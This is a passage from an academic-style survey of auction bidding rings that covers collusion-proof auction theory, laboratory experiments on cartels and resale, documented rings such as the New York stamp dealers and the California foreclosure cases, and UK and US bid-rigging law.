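The veto also stops being effective if the ring can punish a member who refuses to collude. Laffont and Martimort, Che and Kim, and Pavlov all assume that a single refusal ends the collusion and that everyone then bids for herself. Dequiedt's *Efficient Collusion in Optimal Auctions* (2006) instead assumes that the ring can commit the remaining member to a response that hurts the one who refused.

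In one version of Pavlov's auction, the seller cancels the sale if either bidder stays away. If Ann refuses to collude, the ring can have Ben stay away, and she earns nothing, so she would rather accept the ring's plan even if her value is 1. The seller could protect Ann by giving her good terms when Ben is absent, but the ring could then exploit those terms by sending Ann alone.

For two bidders with two possible values, Dequiedt proves that the seller can't escape this problem and does best to treat the ring as a single buyer. Suppose each value is equally likely to be 20 or 30, and members can pass the item to each other. Without collusion, the best auction earns 25 on average. Against the ring, the seller does best by asking 30, which sells three times in four and earns 22.5 on average. If the low value were 10 instead of 20, she would sell only to bidders with high values even without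 collusion, so the ring would not reduce her revenue.

Dequiedt's result is a serious objection if a ring can make such threats credible, and a ring that meets at every sale may be able to. The result is less persuasive for bidders who meet only once, because Ben would have to give up his own chance of a profit to punish Ann. It also assumes only two possible values. Pavlov is unsure how much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from that assumption and how much from the punishments.

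Even without punishment, a refusal may change what the other members believe. Pavlov's main results assume that the others learn nothing from it. *On the Ratifiability of Efficient Cartel Mechanisms in First Price Auctions* questions this assumption in the work of Laffont and Martimort and of Che and Kim. It also studies how information leaked from a knockout could destabilise a ring.

Whether an auction counts as collusion-proof can depend on what bidders infer when a member refuses to collude. Suppose a second-price auction has two uniform bidders and a reserve price of 0.5. If Ben takes Ann's refusal as a sign that she will outbid him at any price, he stays away, and she gets the item for 0.5 whenever she wants it. If each bidder expects this treatment after refusing, their expected profits from refusing total 0.25, but the ring can earn at most 0.208 on average. No agreement could satisfy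 them both, so even an ordinary second-price auction would count as collusion-proof. Pavlov rejects this conclusion as counterintuitive.

Pavlov adds an option to buy the item immediately, to make the auction safe whatever members believe. The price is set so that a bidder with the highest possible value would gain slightly less by buying than she would expect from honest play. In the example, this price is a little above 0.625. The option rules out equilibria in which such bidders do much worse. Pavlov concedes that people often regard such devices as impractical.

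### Risk and what the seller must know

These designs also assume that bidders care only about their average profit. In the fixed-sum auction, a bidder with a value of 0.3 never gets the item. She loses her fee of 0.208 if the other bidder's value is also below 1/2, which happens half the time, and otherwise makes 0.208 on average. A bidder who dislikes risk would want compensation for this gamble, and one who is short of cash might be unable to pay the fee. The seller bears no risk. Pavlov's auction removes the fee, but bidders can still lose money by buying at 0.556 or by receiving less from the winner than they owe the seller.

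The seller and the bidders must also know how bidders' values are distributed. Suppose the seller thinks values go up to 1, but they go up only to 0.8. No auction can then raise more than 0.333 on average from willing bidders. If she demands a fixed sum of 0.417, some bidders will stay away, and under Che and Kim's rules a single absence cancels the sale. An ordinary second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5 would still earn about 0.319 from competing bidders.

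## Laboratory experiments on collusion and resale

Theory often does not predict a single outcome. An English auction with a ring has some equilibria in which the members keep to their agreement and others in which they don't, and an auction with resale has a range of equilibria. Laboratory experiments can show which of these outcomes people reach. Experimenters tell each participant what a fictitious item is worth to her and, if she wins it, pay her the difference between that value and the price. Because they know every value, they can also calculate the price that competition would have produced, which is rarely possible with a real auction.

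### Talking and paying

Bidders who cannot talk to or pay each other rarely collude over a single item. In *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*, Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2020) note that when participants in such auctions depart from the theory, they usually bid too much.

Letting bidders talk to each other can increase collusion. In a pioneering experiment, Isaac and Walker (1985) let bidders in first-price auctions talk freely. Llorente-Saguer and Zultan report in *Collusion and Information Revelation in Auctions* that this substantially increased collusion, mainly because bidders who met repeatedly took turns winning. Phillips, Menkhaus and Coatney (2003) studied bidding rings in repeated English auctions. Hinloopen and colleagues list that experiment among several in which bidders who could talk beforehand sometimes managed to collude.

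Talking is much less useful to bidders who can't take turns winning. Agranov and Yariv gave participants new partners for each auction and found that talk alone lowered bids only a little. Very low prices became common once bidders could also pay each other after the sale. This is surprising, because a winner who will not meet the same people again has no selfish reason to pay them.

### Breaking ranks in English and first-price auctions

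Robinson argued that rings are stable in English auctions but not in first-price ones. Hinloopen and colleagues tested this with 144 students in Amsterdam, half in each format. The students bid in groups of three for at least 35 rounds, and the groups changed every round. Everyone saw all three values, which ranged from 20 to 70 points. A message told the student with the highest value to bid and the other two to stay out. Nothing enforced this agreement, and the students could not talk to or pay each other.

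| | English | First-price |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions in which at least one other member bid | 68% | 92% |
| How often the member with the second-highest value bid | 53% | 86% |
| How often the member with the lowest value bid | 36% | 51% |
| Average price as a share of the second-highest value | 58% | 98% |
| Auctions won by the designated bidder | 93% | 78% |

Rings held together four times as often in the English auction, but still failed there in about two sales out of three. A member who breaks the agreement in an English auction loses nothing by staying in up to her value, and she wins if the designated bidder drops out too early. Of the members who broke the agreement, 63 per cent stayed in until the price was within 5 points of their value.

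In the first-price auction, the few rings that held saved almost nothing. The designated bidder didn't know whether the others would stay out, so she still bid about 97 per cent of the second-highest value. The members who stayed out gave up the profit they could have expected from bidding. Hinloopen and colleagues suggest that some students may have treated the agreement as a promise, even though the experimenters had made it on their behalf.

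A second study with 54 students kept each group of three together throughout. The other members now stayed out of 55 per cent of the English auctions. The difference from the first study was not statistically significant, and there were only nine groups per format, so this is at most weak evidence that familiarity helps.

### When someone else enforces the agreement

Other experiments have found that the first-price auction gives no protection against collusion. Llorente-Saguer and Zultan tested Eső and Schummer's bribery model with 192 participants, who bid in pairs for 50 rounds. Values were uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. The four treatments were first-price and second-price auctions, each with and without bribery. A bidder who accepted a bribe could not bid.

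Eső and Schummer's equilibrium implies a deal in two thirds of the second-price auctions, but theory predicts no bribes in the first-price auction. If a small bribe signals a low value, the other bidder will expect weak competition and bid low after refusing it. Bidders with high values would therefore offer small bribes too, hoping to be refused and then win easily, and the offers would no longer reveal a bidder's value.

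Under both formats, 42 per cent of auctions ended in a deal. Bribers in second-price auctions usually offered less than predicted, while recipients accepted offers above roughly a third of their value, much as predicted.

Failed negotiations did more damage in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions. Deals were most likely when the briber had a high value and the recipient a low one, so in the pairs that went on to bid, bribers' values averaged 41 and recipients' 62. Recipients expected rivals with low values and bid cautiously. After the same rejected offer, a briber bid about 2 more on average than a recipient with the same value, which was enough for bribers to win some items that recipients valued more. Both revenue and efficiency fell. The second-price auction avoided this problem because most bidders bid their values regardless of the negotiation.

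In *Fighting collusion in auctions* (Hu, Offerman and Onderstal, 2011), bidders could pay a fee to form a ring, which then held a knockout like the simple one Asker describes. The experimenters enforced the winner's payment to the other members and those members' promise to stay out of the auction. At least as many rings formed in first-price auctions as in English ones. According to Llorente-Saguer and Zultan, Hu and colleagues attribute this to participants' tendency to overbid in first-price auctions, which makes competing less profitable and so gives them more to gain from a ring.

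Hu and colleagues also tested the Amsterdam auction, which pays a premium to the highest losing bidder. The premium gives bidders who don't expect to win a reason to push up the price. The Amsterdam auction led to less collusion than either standard format.

Llorente-Saguer and Zultan report that in an experiment by Hinloopen and Onderstal, by contrast, every ring in the first-price auction broke down, as Robinson would have expected. Three bidders shared the same known value and voted on whether to collude. If they agreed, the designated bidder paid each of the others a quarter of that value. For an item worth 100, a member would receive 25 for staying out but could make nearly 100 by outbidding a designated bidder who bid close to zero.

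Most of these results fit Marshall and Marx's distinction between a ring that recommends bids and one that controls them. Rings did worse in first-price auctions when members were free to bid, but not when the experimenters kept members from outbidding the designated bidder. Agranov and Yariv's experiment is the exception, because they enforced nothing and still found no significant difference between formats. However, they used a sealed second-price auction instead of an English one, and participants are known to bid their values less often in that format. Their bidders also had to find out each other's values, whereas Hinloopen and colleagues revealed the values to everyone.

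### Knockouts that pick the wrong member

Even an enforced ring may choose the wrong member to bid. Noussair and Seres (2017), in *The Effect of Collusion on Efficiency in Experimental Auctions*, studied items whose value is partly a matter of taste and partly the same for everyone, like a painting that the buyer may resell. Each of their 166 participants at Tilburg University knew the private part of her value exactly but had only a rough signal of the common part, and bid in a second-price auction against another participant and a weaker, computerised bidder.

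If both participants agreed to form a ring, they could chat and then hold a knockout. The higher bidder went to the sale alone and paid the other the lower of the two knockout bids. In theory, such a ring should reduce waste, because the designated bidder learns something about her partner's signal from the knockout. The table shows how much of the greatest possible gain from trade was lost.

| Treatment | Participants | Chose to join a ring | Loss with a ring | Loss without a ring |
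|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private values only | 32 | 70% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Common component varies little | 54 | 78% | 11.7% | 6.2% |
| Common component varies widely | 40 | 82% | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| Same as above, rings forbidden | 40 | – | – | 5.1% |

Participants with high values were less willing to join a ring, so comparing pairs that colluded with pairs that declined could be misleading. But allowing rings also reduced efficiency compared with forbidding them. When the common component varied widely, the seller received 26 per cent of the possible gain if a ring formed and 69 per cent if rings were forbidden.

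The knockout worked badly because members' bids revealed too little. In the treatment where the common component varied little, an extra 100 coins of private value raised a member's knockout bid by only about 17 coins, compared with a predicted 56. With bids so close, chance differences in how people bid could easily decide who went to the sale. The chat helped little because members understated their signals about the common component and claimed private values that had almost no relation to their real ones.

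In the treatment with private values only, losing members also received 204 coins on average, against a predicted 130, while designated bidders made 119 instead of the predicted 288. The loser's own bid set her payment, which in theory gives members a reason to overbid. Participants with high values were more likely to become the designated bidder, so it is understandable that they hesitated to join.

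### Colluding without talking

Silent collusion is easier when there are several items to share. In *Collusion in private value ascending price auctions*, Sherstyuk ran 15 auctions with each of 24 groups of three students. Each auction offered two identical items at a reserve price of 10, and each student wanted only one. Competition should push the price up to the lowest of the three students' values. If all three instead bid 10 and the winners are chosen at random, each has a two-thirds chance of buying at that price.

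Sherstyuk varied how much the students could gain by colluding by changing the range of their values. A student with the highest possible value expects 60 from colluding in either case, but she expects about 7 from competing when values are between 90 and 100, and 33 when they are between 50 and 100. In some sessions students could match each other's bids, and in others each bid had to beat the last. Prices in the table are on a scale from 0 per cent, the reserve price, to 100 per cent, the competitive price.

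| Students | Values | Matching bids | Average price level | Later auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 90–100 | Allowed | 56% | 35% |
| Melbourne | 90–100 | Not allowed | 59% | 54% |
| Melbourne | 50–100 | Allowed | 103% | 104% |
| Melbourne | 50–100 | Not allowed | 102% | 102% |
| Caltech | 90–100 | Allowed | 31% | 25% |
| Caltech | 50–100 | Allowed | 45% | 24% |

The Melbourne students colluded only when competition left them almost nothing, while the Caltech students also colluded when it left them more. Most of the Caltech students had taken part in market experiments before, but Sherstyuk also paid them more per point than the Melbourne students who bid under the same rules, so either experience or pay could explain the difference.

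Matching a low bid let a student signal that she was willing to share. When the rules prevented this, two of the four Melbourne groups with values between 90 and 100 took turns staying out instead. Collusion caused little inefficiency, because students with low values often stepped aside voluntarily.

In the earlier example, Emma and Finn divide two different items by each bidding first on the one they prefer. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, in *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, looked for this behaviour in 120 experimental markets. Groups of two or five students took part together in up to 25 auctions without talking. In some markets, owning both items was worth 50 or 101 on top of their separate values, which ranged from 1 to 100. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk counted a market as collusive if its average price was less than half of what bidders would pay if they competed for each item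 separately.

With two bidders and no extra value for owning both items, 3 of 30 markets with first-time participants were collusive, compared with 7 of 12 markets whose participants had already bid in a two-person market. With an extra value of 50, 5 of 16 markets with first-time participants were collusive. These pairs often took turns buying both items, which preserved the extra value they would have lost by dividing them. When the extra value was 101, none of the 16 first-time pairs colluded. No five-person market was collusive under any treatment.

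Open bidding seems to make silent collusion easier when several items are for sale. Llorente-Saguer and Zultan cite several other experiments in which ascending auctions for multiple units led to more silent collusion than sealed bids did. But Kwasnica and Sherstyuk kept the same students paired throughout, so a student who broke an understanding could expect retaliation in later auctions as well as in the current one. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about strangers who meet at a single sale.

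### Speculators and resale

To collude through resale, strangers must coordinate with even less help. Garratt and Georganas (2021), in *Auctions with Speculators*, ran an experiment with 352 participants, based on Garratt and Tröger's theory of speculation. In the simplest treatment, an ordinary bidder with a value between 0 and 100 faced a speculator. They bid in a sealed second-price auction, and the winner could then offer the item to the other at a price she chose. Participants kept the same role for 40 auctions but changed partners.

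Garratt and Georganas expected participants to settle on one of two equilibria. In one, both bidders bid their values, so the speculator bids zero. In the other, the ordinary bidder always bids zero, and the speculator bids at least 50, wins, pays nothing and resells at 50.

Speculators tried for the second outcome, bidding 50 or more, in 58 per cent of auctions. Ordinary bidders yielded, bidding below 5, in only 15 per cent, though this rose from 8 per cent in the first ten auctions to 20 per cent in the last ten. Both sides followed the speculative equilibrium in 8 per cent of auctions and the value-bidding one in 6 per cent. Speculators who won the auction lost 14 points on average.

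Speculators who won for almost nothing asked for about 40 on average instead of 50, which Garratt and Georganas describe as sharing the gain. If the ordinary bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, asking 40 brings in 24 on average and asking 50 brings in 25. The lower price costs the speculator only 1 on average but raises the ordinary bidder's expected profit from 12.5 to 18.

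Adding a second ordinary bidder made speculation much harder. All three participants followed the speculative equilibrium in only 0.2 per cent of auctions, and winning speculators lost 32 on average. The seller received 44.8 on average, compared with the 32.7 that value bidding would have brought in. The speculator's presence probably explains only part of this difference, since participants often overbid in second-price auctions without a speculator. Garratt and Georganas compared the seller's revenue with a theoretical figure, not with revenue from the same auction run without a speculator.

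This experiment is relevant to the coordination problem in *Collusion via Resale*, although it does not test that paper's equilibria, in which every bidder may want the item and a random signal selects the designated bidder. Garratt and Georganas's participants knew from the start who the reseller would be, and they still rarely coordinated. Bidders who also had to agree on how to read a signal would have a harder task. But a designated bidder who has some use for the item loses less if she fails to resell it, so she may be more willing to try. In separate sessions, keeping participants in the same groups helped them coordinate, and both of the experiment's equilibria became more common in the later rounds.

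Resale can also change how people bid when there is no speculator. Garratt and Georganas cite a 2011 experiment by Georganas in which two ordinary bidders could trade after the auction. Some participants with low values bid far above those values, as a speculator would, while those with high values bid close to theirs.

Bidders accommodate speculators more readily when there are two items for sale. *Entry by Successful Speculators in Auctions with Resale* reports an experiment in which one bidder wanted both items, and one or two speculators could choose to enter. All the items sold at the same price, so bidding hard for the second item would have raised the price of both. The bidder reduced her demand, let a speculator win an item, and then bargained to buy it. This encouraged speculators to enter. When there were two potential speculators, each entered less often, but competition between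 them raised the auction price. Speculators made money on average except when more than one entered.

### Enforcement, stakes and the risk of punishment

In several of these experiments, the software transferred the side payments and stopped the losing members from bidding, which an illegal ring has to do for itself. Noussair and Seres found that 70 to 82 per cent of their participants chose to join a ring. This result therefore shows how attractive a reliable ring is, but is little evidence of how many real rings would survive. When Hinloopen and colleagues left members free to break the agreement, most rings failed.

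The stakes were also small, with average earnings of about €12 to €18 per person in the experiments of Hinloopen and colleagues, Noussair and Seres, and Llorente-Saguer and Zultan. A contractor with millions at stake has more reason to cheat a ring, but also more reason to find a way to sustain it, so small stakes could bias the results in either direction.

Most participants faced no penalty for colluding. Hinloopen and Onderstal added one in a 2014 experiment. Hinloopen and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that antitrust policy does not work in English auctions and works only partly in first-price auctions. In first-price auctions, ordinary enforcement made rings less likely to form, less stable and less likely to form again. A leniency programme, which reduces the penalty for a member who reports the ring, deterred no additional rings. It made the existing ones more stable and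 lowered the price they paid, perhaps because members feared that a partner they cheated would report them.

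## Records of rings that were caught

A few real rings have left records that show how they chose a buyer, what members paid each other and who lost money. These rings settled for themselves what they could do and how much was at stake, whereas an experimenter decides these things for a laboratory ring.

### The booksellers at Ruxley Lodge

The earliest of these records comes from the Ruxley Lodge sale of October 1919, after which 81 booksellers held their nested knockouts. Rare Book Hub, a website for book collectors, describes the sale using the research behind Freeman and Ing's *Anatomy of an Auction*, a 1990 book about it. The auction raised £3,714, of which the ring paid £3,161 for 447 lots. To make the ring harder to notice, a small group did the bidding in return for a share of the profits. The group ignored the poorest lots, but when outsiders competed for books the ring wanted, it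 sometimes pushed prices close to retail, which discouraged them from bidding again.

Asker puts the ring's profit from the knockouts at £10,292, while Rare Book Hub puts it at £15,981. The seller received about 23 per cent of what the members finally paid for the books by Asker's figure, and 16.5 per cent by Rare Book Hub's. The prospectus for *Anatomy of an Auction* puts the auction total at less than a sixth of the library's wholesale value, which fits the higher figure better. Asker's figure may leave out one of the rounds. Neither figure measures the seller's loss, because members overbid in the knockouts.

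### The stamp dealers and their driver

A much fuller record survives of a ring of 11 wholesale stamp dealers, which operated mainly at New York auction houses for 15 to 20 years, until July 1997. Asker obtained records of a year of the ring's bids and side payments from the New York Attorney General's office. The records came from faxes and notes kept by one member, who was notorious within the ring for fearing that the others would not pay him what they owed.

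Before each sale, members sent sealed bids to a New York taxi and limousine driver employed by the ring. The driver told them who had won the knockout for each lot and passed the bids to a member who worked out the side payments, which the members settled every quarter. He then usually went to the auction and bid for the winners, using each winning knockout bid as his limit. A winner therefore couldn't stop early or bid beyond the limit without the ring finding out.

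The driver earned $30 an hour, plus $50 per auction from each member who took part. He could have made more by telling one member what the others had bid, but according to sworn testimony he never did.

Asker illustrates the payment rule with lot 49 at Sotheby's on 24 June 1997, which the ring bought for $6,750 after four members had bid for it in the knockout. The rule divides the difference between the auction price and the second-highest knockout bid into steps, with one step ending at each losing bid above the auction price. The winner keeps half of each step, and the losers whose bids reached the top of that step share the other half equally.

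| Member | Knockout bid | Step from $6,750 to $7,500 | Step from $7,500 to $8,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | Pays $375 | Pays $250 | Pays $625 |
| G | $8,000 | Receives $187.50 | Receives $250 | Receives $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | Receives $187.50 | – | Receives $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | – | – | Nothing |

The lot cost A $7,375 in all. The auction price was already above J's bid, so his staying away had saved the ring no money and he received nothing.

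Until the late 1980s, the winner and the eligible losers split each step equally, as in a nested knockout. Under that rule, A would have paid $750, G would have received $500, and B would have received $250. Both rules reward losers for bidding more. Under the later rule, B could have collected another $100 by bidding $7,900 instead of $7,500, and the money would have come from G's share.

The ring seems to have had little trouble with discipline. In its early years it expelled at least two members, one for not paying his debts and another because the others thought he only wanted side payments. Asker found no sign that members who lost a knockout went on to bid at the sale anyway, although the ring may have failed to notice. When one auction house let the dealers know it suspected a ring, they stopped colluding there. In the ring's last few years, they also spread their bids among several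 agents, some of whom knew nothing about the ring.

### Members who came for the side payments

The ring expelled one member for living off side payments, but the problem continued. Another member, whom Asker calls D, testified that his aim was to "make money from these people as opposed to actually buying the stamps". In knockouts with at least one other bidder, D made the highest bid 10 per cent of the time but received a side payment 20 per cent of the time. Member A received payments about as often as D but made the highest bid more than three times as often.

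Over the year, D received $22,251 more than he paid out, and G received $21,574 more. The largest contributor, E, paid out $74,418 more than he received. Asker estimates that when two members competed in the knockout and the ring won the lot, weak members as a group took about $22 of the average gain of $27, although in theory payments that rise with a member's bid should keep weak members from taking more than they contribute.

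He suggests that the stronger dealers may have kept them because an excluded member could have reported the ring to the authorities in exchange for immunity. If so, part of what D and G received was payment for their silence.

No more than eight of the 11 members ever bid in the same knockout, even though a low bid offered some chance of a payment. Asker thinks members may have held back because they feared for their reputations or did not find bidding worth their time.

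### Working back from bids to values

The simplest measure of the seller's loss is the difference between the second-highest knockout bid and the price the ring paid. The difference is $1,250 for lot 49 and $514,900 for the whole year. But this measure assumes that the dealers bid their values in the knockout, and they had reason to bid more.

Asker corrects for this by assuming that each member chose the bid that was best for him, given how the others were bidding. Suppose two members enter the knockout, and one of them considers raising his bid, b, by a dollar. If he loses the knockout and the ring wins the lot, the extra dollar brings him another 50 cents. The risk is that it wins him a lot he would otherwise have missed, at a total cost of about b. If the lot is worth only v to him, he then loses b − v. At the best bid, the two effects balance:

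(b − v) × [h(b)G(b) + H(b)g(b)] = ½ × H(b) × [1 − G(b)]

Here H(b) is the chance that b beats every outsider, and G(b) is the chance that it beats the other member. The densities h(b) and g(b) are the rates at which those chances rise with b.

Suppose a ring member's bid of $100 has a 50 per cent chance of beating the outsiders and a 60 per cent chance of beating the other member, and that another dollar would raise the first chance by 1 percentage point and the second by 2. The extra dollar brings in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 cents, on average. It raises his chance of winning the lot by 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.016. His bid must therefore exceed his value by $0.10/0.016, or $6.25, so the lot is worth $93.75 to him. In one of Asker's estimates, a dealer who values a lot at $800 bids $877.

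Asker estimates the chances in this formula from data on 1,781 lots in 11 sales between June 1996 and June 1997. The lots ranged from cheap ones to a few that sold for more than $10,000, so he first adjusts for what the auction catalogues reported about each lot. Dealers who inspected the stamps also knew things the catalogues left out. If a lot looked better than its description, every member would bid more for it. Without accounting for this, Asker would mistake differences between lots for differences between dealers. He separates the two by comparing how bids vary within a lot and between lots.

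Under one of his assumptions, this adjustment lowers the seller's estimated average loss from $106 to $37 per lot. The lower figure is more credible because the adjusted model comes much closer to reproducing the actual difference between second-highest knockout bids and auction prices.

Asker estimates losses only for lots with two members in the knockout. His adjustment for the catalogue information requires bids to rise in proportion to a lot's value, which he finds they do in his model with two bidders but not with more. He tried a different version for three bidders, but it gave implausible results.

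This restriction leaves out most of the money.

| Members in the knockout | Lots | Share of lots the ring won | Simple measure of sellers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 623 | 19% | – |
| 2 | 367 | 36% | $8,920 |
| 3 | 260 | 48% | $50,095 |
| 4 | 196 | 69% | $97,540 |
| 5 | 144 | 68% | $60,760 |
| 6 | 91 | 74% | $66,415 |
| 7 | 74 | 86% | $132,470 |
| 8 | 26 | 96% | $98,700 |

Two-member knockouts account for less than 2 per cent of sellers' losses on the simple measure. Larger knockouts were more likely to include the two bidders with the highest values, but overbidding also tends to increase with more members. Asker therefore finds it unclear whether extrapolating from two-member knockouts would overstate or understate losses in larger ones. Using this extrapolation, he estimates sellers' total losses for the year at between $207,000 and $269,000, about half the simple measure.

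### What sellers and outsiders lost

The data are also incomplete for lots the ring won. The price shows roughly what each lot was worth to the strongest outsider, but not to the second-strongest, who might have set the price in open competition.

This matters when the ring overpaid. In the earlier example, the ring pays 85 for a lot that its strongest member values at 80 and the strongest outsider values at 85. If a second outsider also values it at 85, the price would have been 85 even without the ring, so the ring doesn't affect the seller. If no other outsider values it at more than 80, the seller gains 5, as before. The first case corresponds to Asker's upper-bound assumption about sellers' losses and the second to his lower-bound assumption.

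| Lots won by the ring, two members in the knockout | Upper-bound assumption | Lower-bound assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss to the seller per lot | $37 | $27 |
| Lots on which the seller lost | 27% | 27% |
| Average price cut on those lots | 17% | 17% |
| Lots on which the seller gained | 0% | 19% |
| Average price increase on those lots | – | 7% |

The estimates are imprecise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval for the average loss of $23 to $82 under the upper-bound assumption and $16 to $74 under the lower-bound one. The estimates also leave out any gain to sellers on lots that the ring lost after pushing up the price. D thought that the auction houses probably earned as much with the ring as they would have without it. He had an interest in believing this, but judging by the estimates, he seems to have been nearly right about many of the lots.

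Overbidding cost the ring money too. On 19 per cent of the lots it won, it paid more than the lot was worth to the member who had won the knockout. This reduced its average gain from $37 to $26 per lot, about 72 per cent of what an ideal ring would have earned. Neither figure depends on what the second-strongest outsider would have bid. One dealer left the ring in the late 1980s because he felt its internal prices were too high.

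Outsiders lost money in two ways under the lower-bound assumption. First, the ring sometimes bought lots that outsiders valued more, which cost them an average of $10 for every lot the ring won. Second, outsiders sometimes had to outbid the ring's inflated limit. This would have cost them an average of $104 per lot if the ring had been the closest rival on every lot it lost, but the auction price matched the ring's highest knockout bid on only 11.5 per cent of those lots. Adjusting for this and for the ring losing about twice as many lots as it won, Asker converts the $104 to about $20 per lot won.

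The two losses together come to about $30, slightly more than the seller's $27. Since the $20 went to sellers, the sellers' net loss would be even smaller. Asker concludes that outsiders probably lost at least as much as sellers. This conclusion is less certain than his estimates for the ring itself, because outsiders lost nothing under the upper-bound assumption.

Giving lots to the wrong bidder wasted about $11 per lot the ring won, less than 1 per cent of the lots' value. The loss would have been much greater if the ring had driven other dealers away. Asker estimates that total value would have fallen by 29 per cent without any outsiders, but he could not tell whether the ring kept anyone away.

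### Rings at property auctions

Estimated price cuts were larger in real estate. Asker describes a 1997 study by John Kwoka, *The Price Effects of Bidding Conspiracies*, which used bids and side payments from 30 knockouts in which a ring divided up properties. The rule for side payments was clear in only ten of them, so Kwoka made assumptions about the rest and estimated that the ring had lowered prices by up to 32 per cent. This figure is not directly comparable with the 17 per cent for stamps, which is an average over the lots where sellers lost money.

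Property rings can last as long as the stamp ring did. In a 1991 lawsuit summarised by NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, the District of Columbia alleged that 12 real estate speculators had rigged public auctions since at least 1976 and held private auctions for the same properties afterwards. Ten settled for a total of $168,500, and the court ordered the other two to pay $246,882.

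More recently, American prosecutors have pursued rings at foreclosure auctions, where lenders sell the homes of borrowers who stopped paying their mortgages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Answering Brief for the United States of America*, filed in a 2018 appeal, describes a ring that operated in two California counties from 2008 to 2011. The brief is the prosecution's account, but it draws on evidence from a trial in which the jury convicted all three defendants.

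Members agreed not to bid by using signals such as a wink, or by asking a rival whether he was "willing to work". After the public auction they held a knockout, which they called a round, to decide who got the property and how much the others received. They preferred to pay in cash because it was hard to trace. To exclude free riders like Dan, Greg Casorso, one of the defendants, required anyone who wanted to join a round with him to first show the auctioneer enough money to qualify as a bidder and then bid at the public auction. He called this "stress testing".

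At one sale the lender set an opening bid of $144,315, and Casorso bought the property for a penny more. Bradley Roemer, another member, would have outbid him in open competition. Roemer paid Casorso afterwards and took the property without bidding at the public auction. The ring had in effect paid the reserve price, as an all-inclusive ring does in theory.

In another case, Roemer paid $326,700 at the public auction and divided $36,600 among the other ring members. He had been prepared to bid the extra $36,600 in public, which would have raised the price by about 11 per cent. The seller may have lost less than $36,600, because in open competition Roemer would have had to pay only enough to beat the next bidder, and the other members had a reason to push up the price in the round.

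The sentencing court found that Michael Marr, who owned one of the largest buyers at these auctions, had rigged 378 sales worth $69.9 million. It sentenced him to 30 months in prison and fined him $1.4 million, 2 per cent of the value of those sales. Two of his employees, including Casorso, received 18 and 21 months.

The proceeds of a foreclosure sale go first to the lender, then to other creditors, and any money left over goes to the former homeowner. A ring can therefore hurt people who have just lost their homes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bringing Down the House*, prosecutors charged more than 125 investors with rigging foreclosure auctions after the 2008 financial crisis, and homeowners received more than $4 million in restitution.

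### What the law prohibits

The Ruxley booksellers broke no law, because rings were legal in the United Kingdom until 1927. The *Auctions (Bidding Agreements) Act 1927* made it a crime for a dealer to offer or give anyone a reward for not bidding, and for anyone to accept one from a dealer. It defines a dealer as someone who regularly buys at auctions to resell. During the parliamentary debate, one member proposed replacing "dealer" with "person", according to Hansard's *Auctions (Bidding Agreements) Bill* (1927). The Act kept "dealer", so it does not cover two private collectors who pay each other not to bid.

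Dealers may still buy together if they put a genuine joint purchase agreement in writing and give the auctioneer a copy before the sale. The *Auctions (Bidding Agreements) Act 1969* raised the maximum sentence to two years in prison and allowed courts to ban offenders from auctions for up to three years. It also lets the seller cancel the sale if a member of the ring is a dealer. If the buyer doesn't return the goods, every member of the ring is liable for the seller's whole loss.

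These Acts remain in force, but prosecutors have rarely used them. Art@Law's *Changes in the law make auction rings easier to prosecute*, written by two art lawyers shortly before changes due in April 2014, counts only two successful reported prosecutions. The lawyers explain that the Enterprise Act 2002 created a broader offence of bid rigging, which is not limited to dealers and carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors originally had to prove dishonesty, but in 2013 Parliament removed that requirement and tightened the exception for bidders who disclose their arrangement. Antiques Trade Gazette's *Relevant information at heart of new joint bidding rules* lists what these bidders must now tell the auctioneer, including who is involved, what they have agreed and which lots the agreement covers.

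In the United States, bid rigging is a crime under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Individuals face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Courts treat bid rigging as illegal per se, so prosecutors must prove the agreement but not that it caused harm. Marr and his employees wanted the jury to weigh the harm to competition against any benefits, but the trial judge refused to allow this. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, confirmed that the charge was a per se offence. The same court had already ruled in *United States v. Joyce* (Justia, 2018) that another member of the foreclosure ring could not present evidence that his conduct had good effects.

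A ring therefore could not defend itself by showing that its knockout always gave the item to the right member, or that sellers earned as much as they would have without it. But section 1 applies only to agreements. The bidders in *Collusion via Resale* follow a random signal and their own interests without agreeing to anything, so it is hard to see what a prosecutor could charge them with.

### How rings come to light

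Several of these rings came to light because someone disclosed them. A dealer outside the stamp ring reported it to the authorities. The Ruxley booksellers' ring was legal, but they had tried to hide it to protect their reputations. According to Rare Book Monthly's *A Book Still Worth Reading* (2011), the story leaked after members quarrelled, and one participant's detailed records later surfaced.

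In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced its first reward to an antitrust whistleblower, worth $1 million. The tip concerned online auctions of used cars run by a company that another firm, EBlock, had bought in 2020. According to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Antitrust Division Pays First Ever Whistleblower Reward* (2026), the company and a competitor agreed on the most that either would bid for certain cars, and kept a shared stock of vehicles. They also placed fake bids under the names of real dealers to make others pay more. Most auctions are designed on the assumption that the company running the auction cannot be part of the ring, but here it was. The Department of Justice's *U.S. v. EBLOCK Corporation* states that EBlock tried to stop the scheme after discovering it in January 2021, but it continued for about another year. In January 2026 EBlock entered into a deferred prosecution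 agreement, which postpones prosecution while the company meets certain conditions.

The known cases may not be typical. Rings that fell apart after one sale are unlikely to appear among them, so the long life of the stamp ring doesn't show how long most rings last. Rings that take turns instead of making side payments have no accounts for an investigator to find. It isn't clear whether known rings did more or less damage than undetected ones. Large price cuts may attract attention, but a ring careful enough to avoid detection may also be better at keeping prices down.

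Even good records contain more information about the ring than about the auction. Asker had every member's knockout bid for most lots but did not know how many outsiders had bid against the ring. Criminal trials may not supply the missing information, because American prosecutors can convict a ring without proving what the seller lost. Economists have also developed statistical tests to look for signs of collusion in sellers' own records, which cover many more auctions, including those where nobody has confessed.

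## What bidding data show about joint bids and rings

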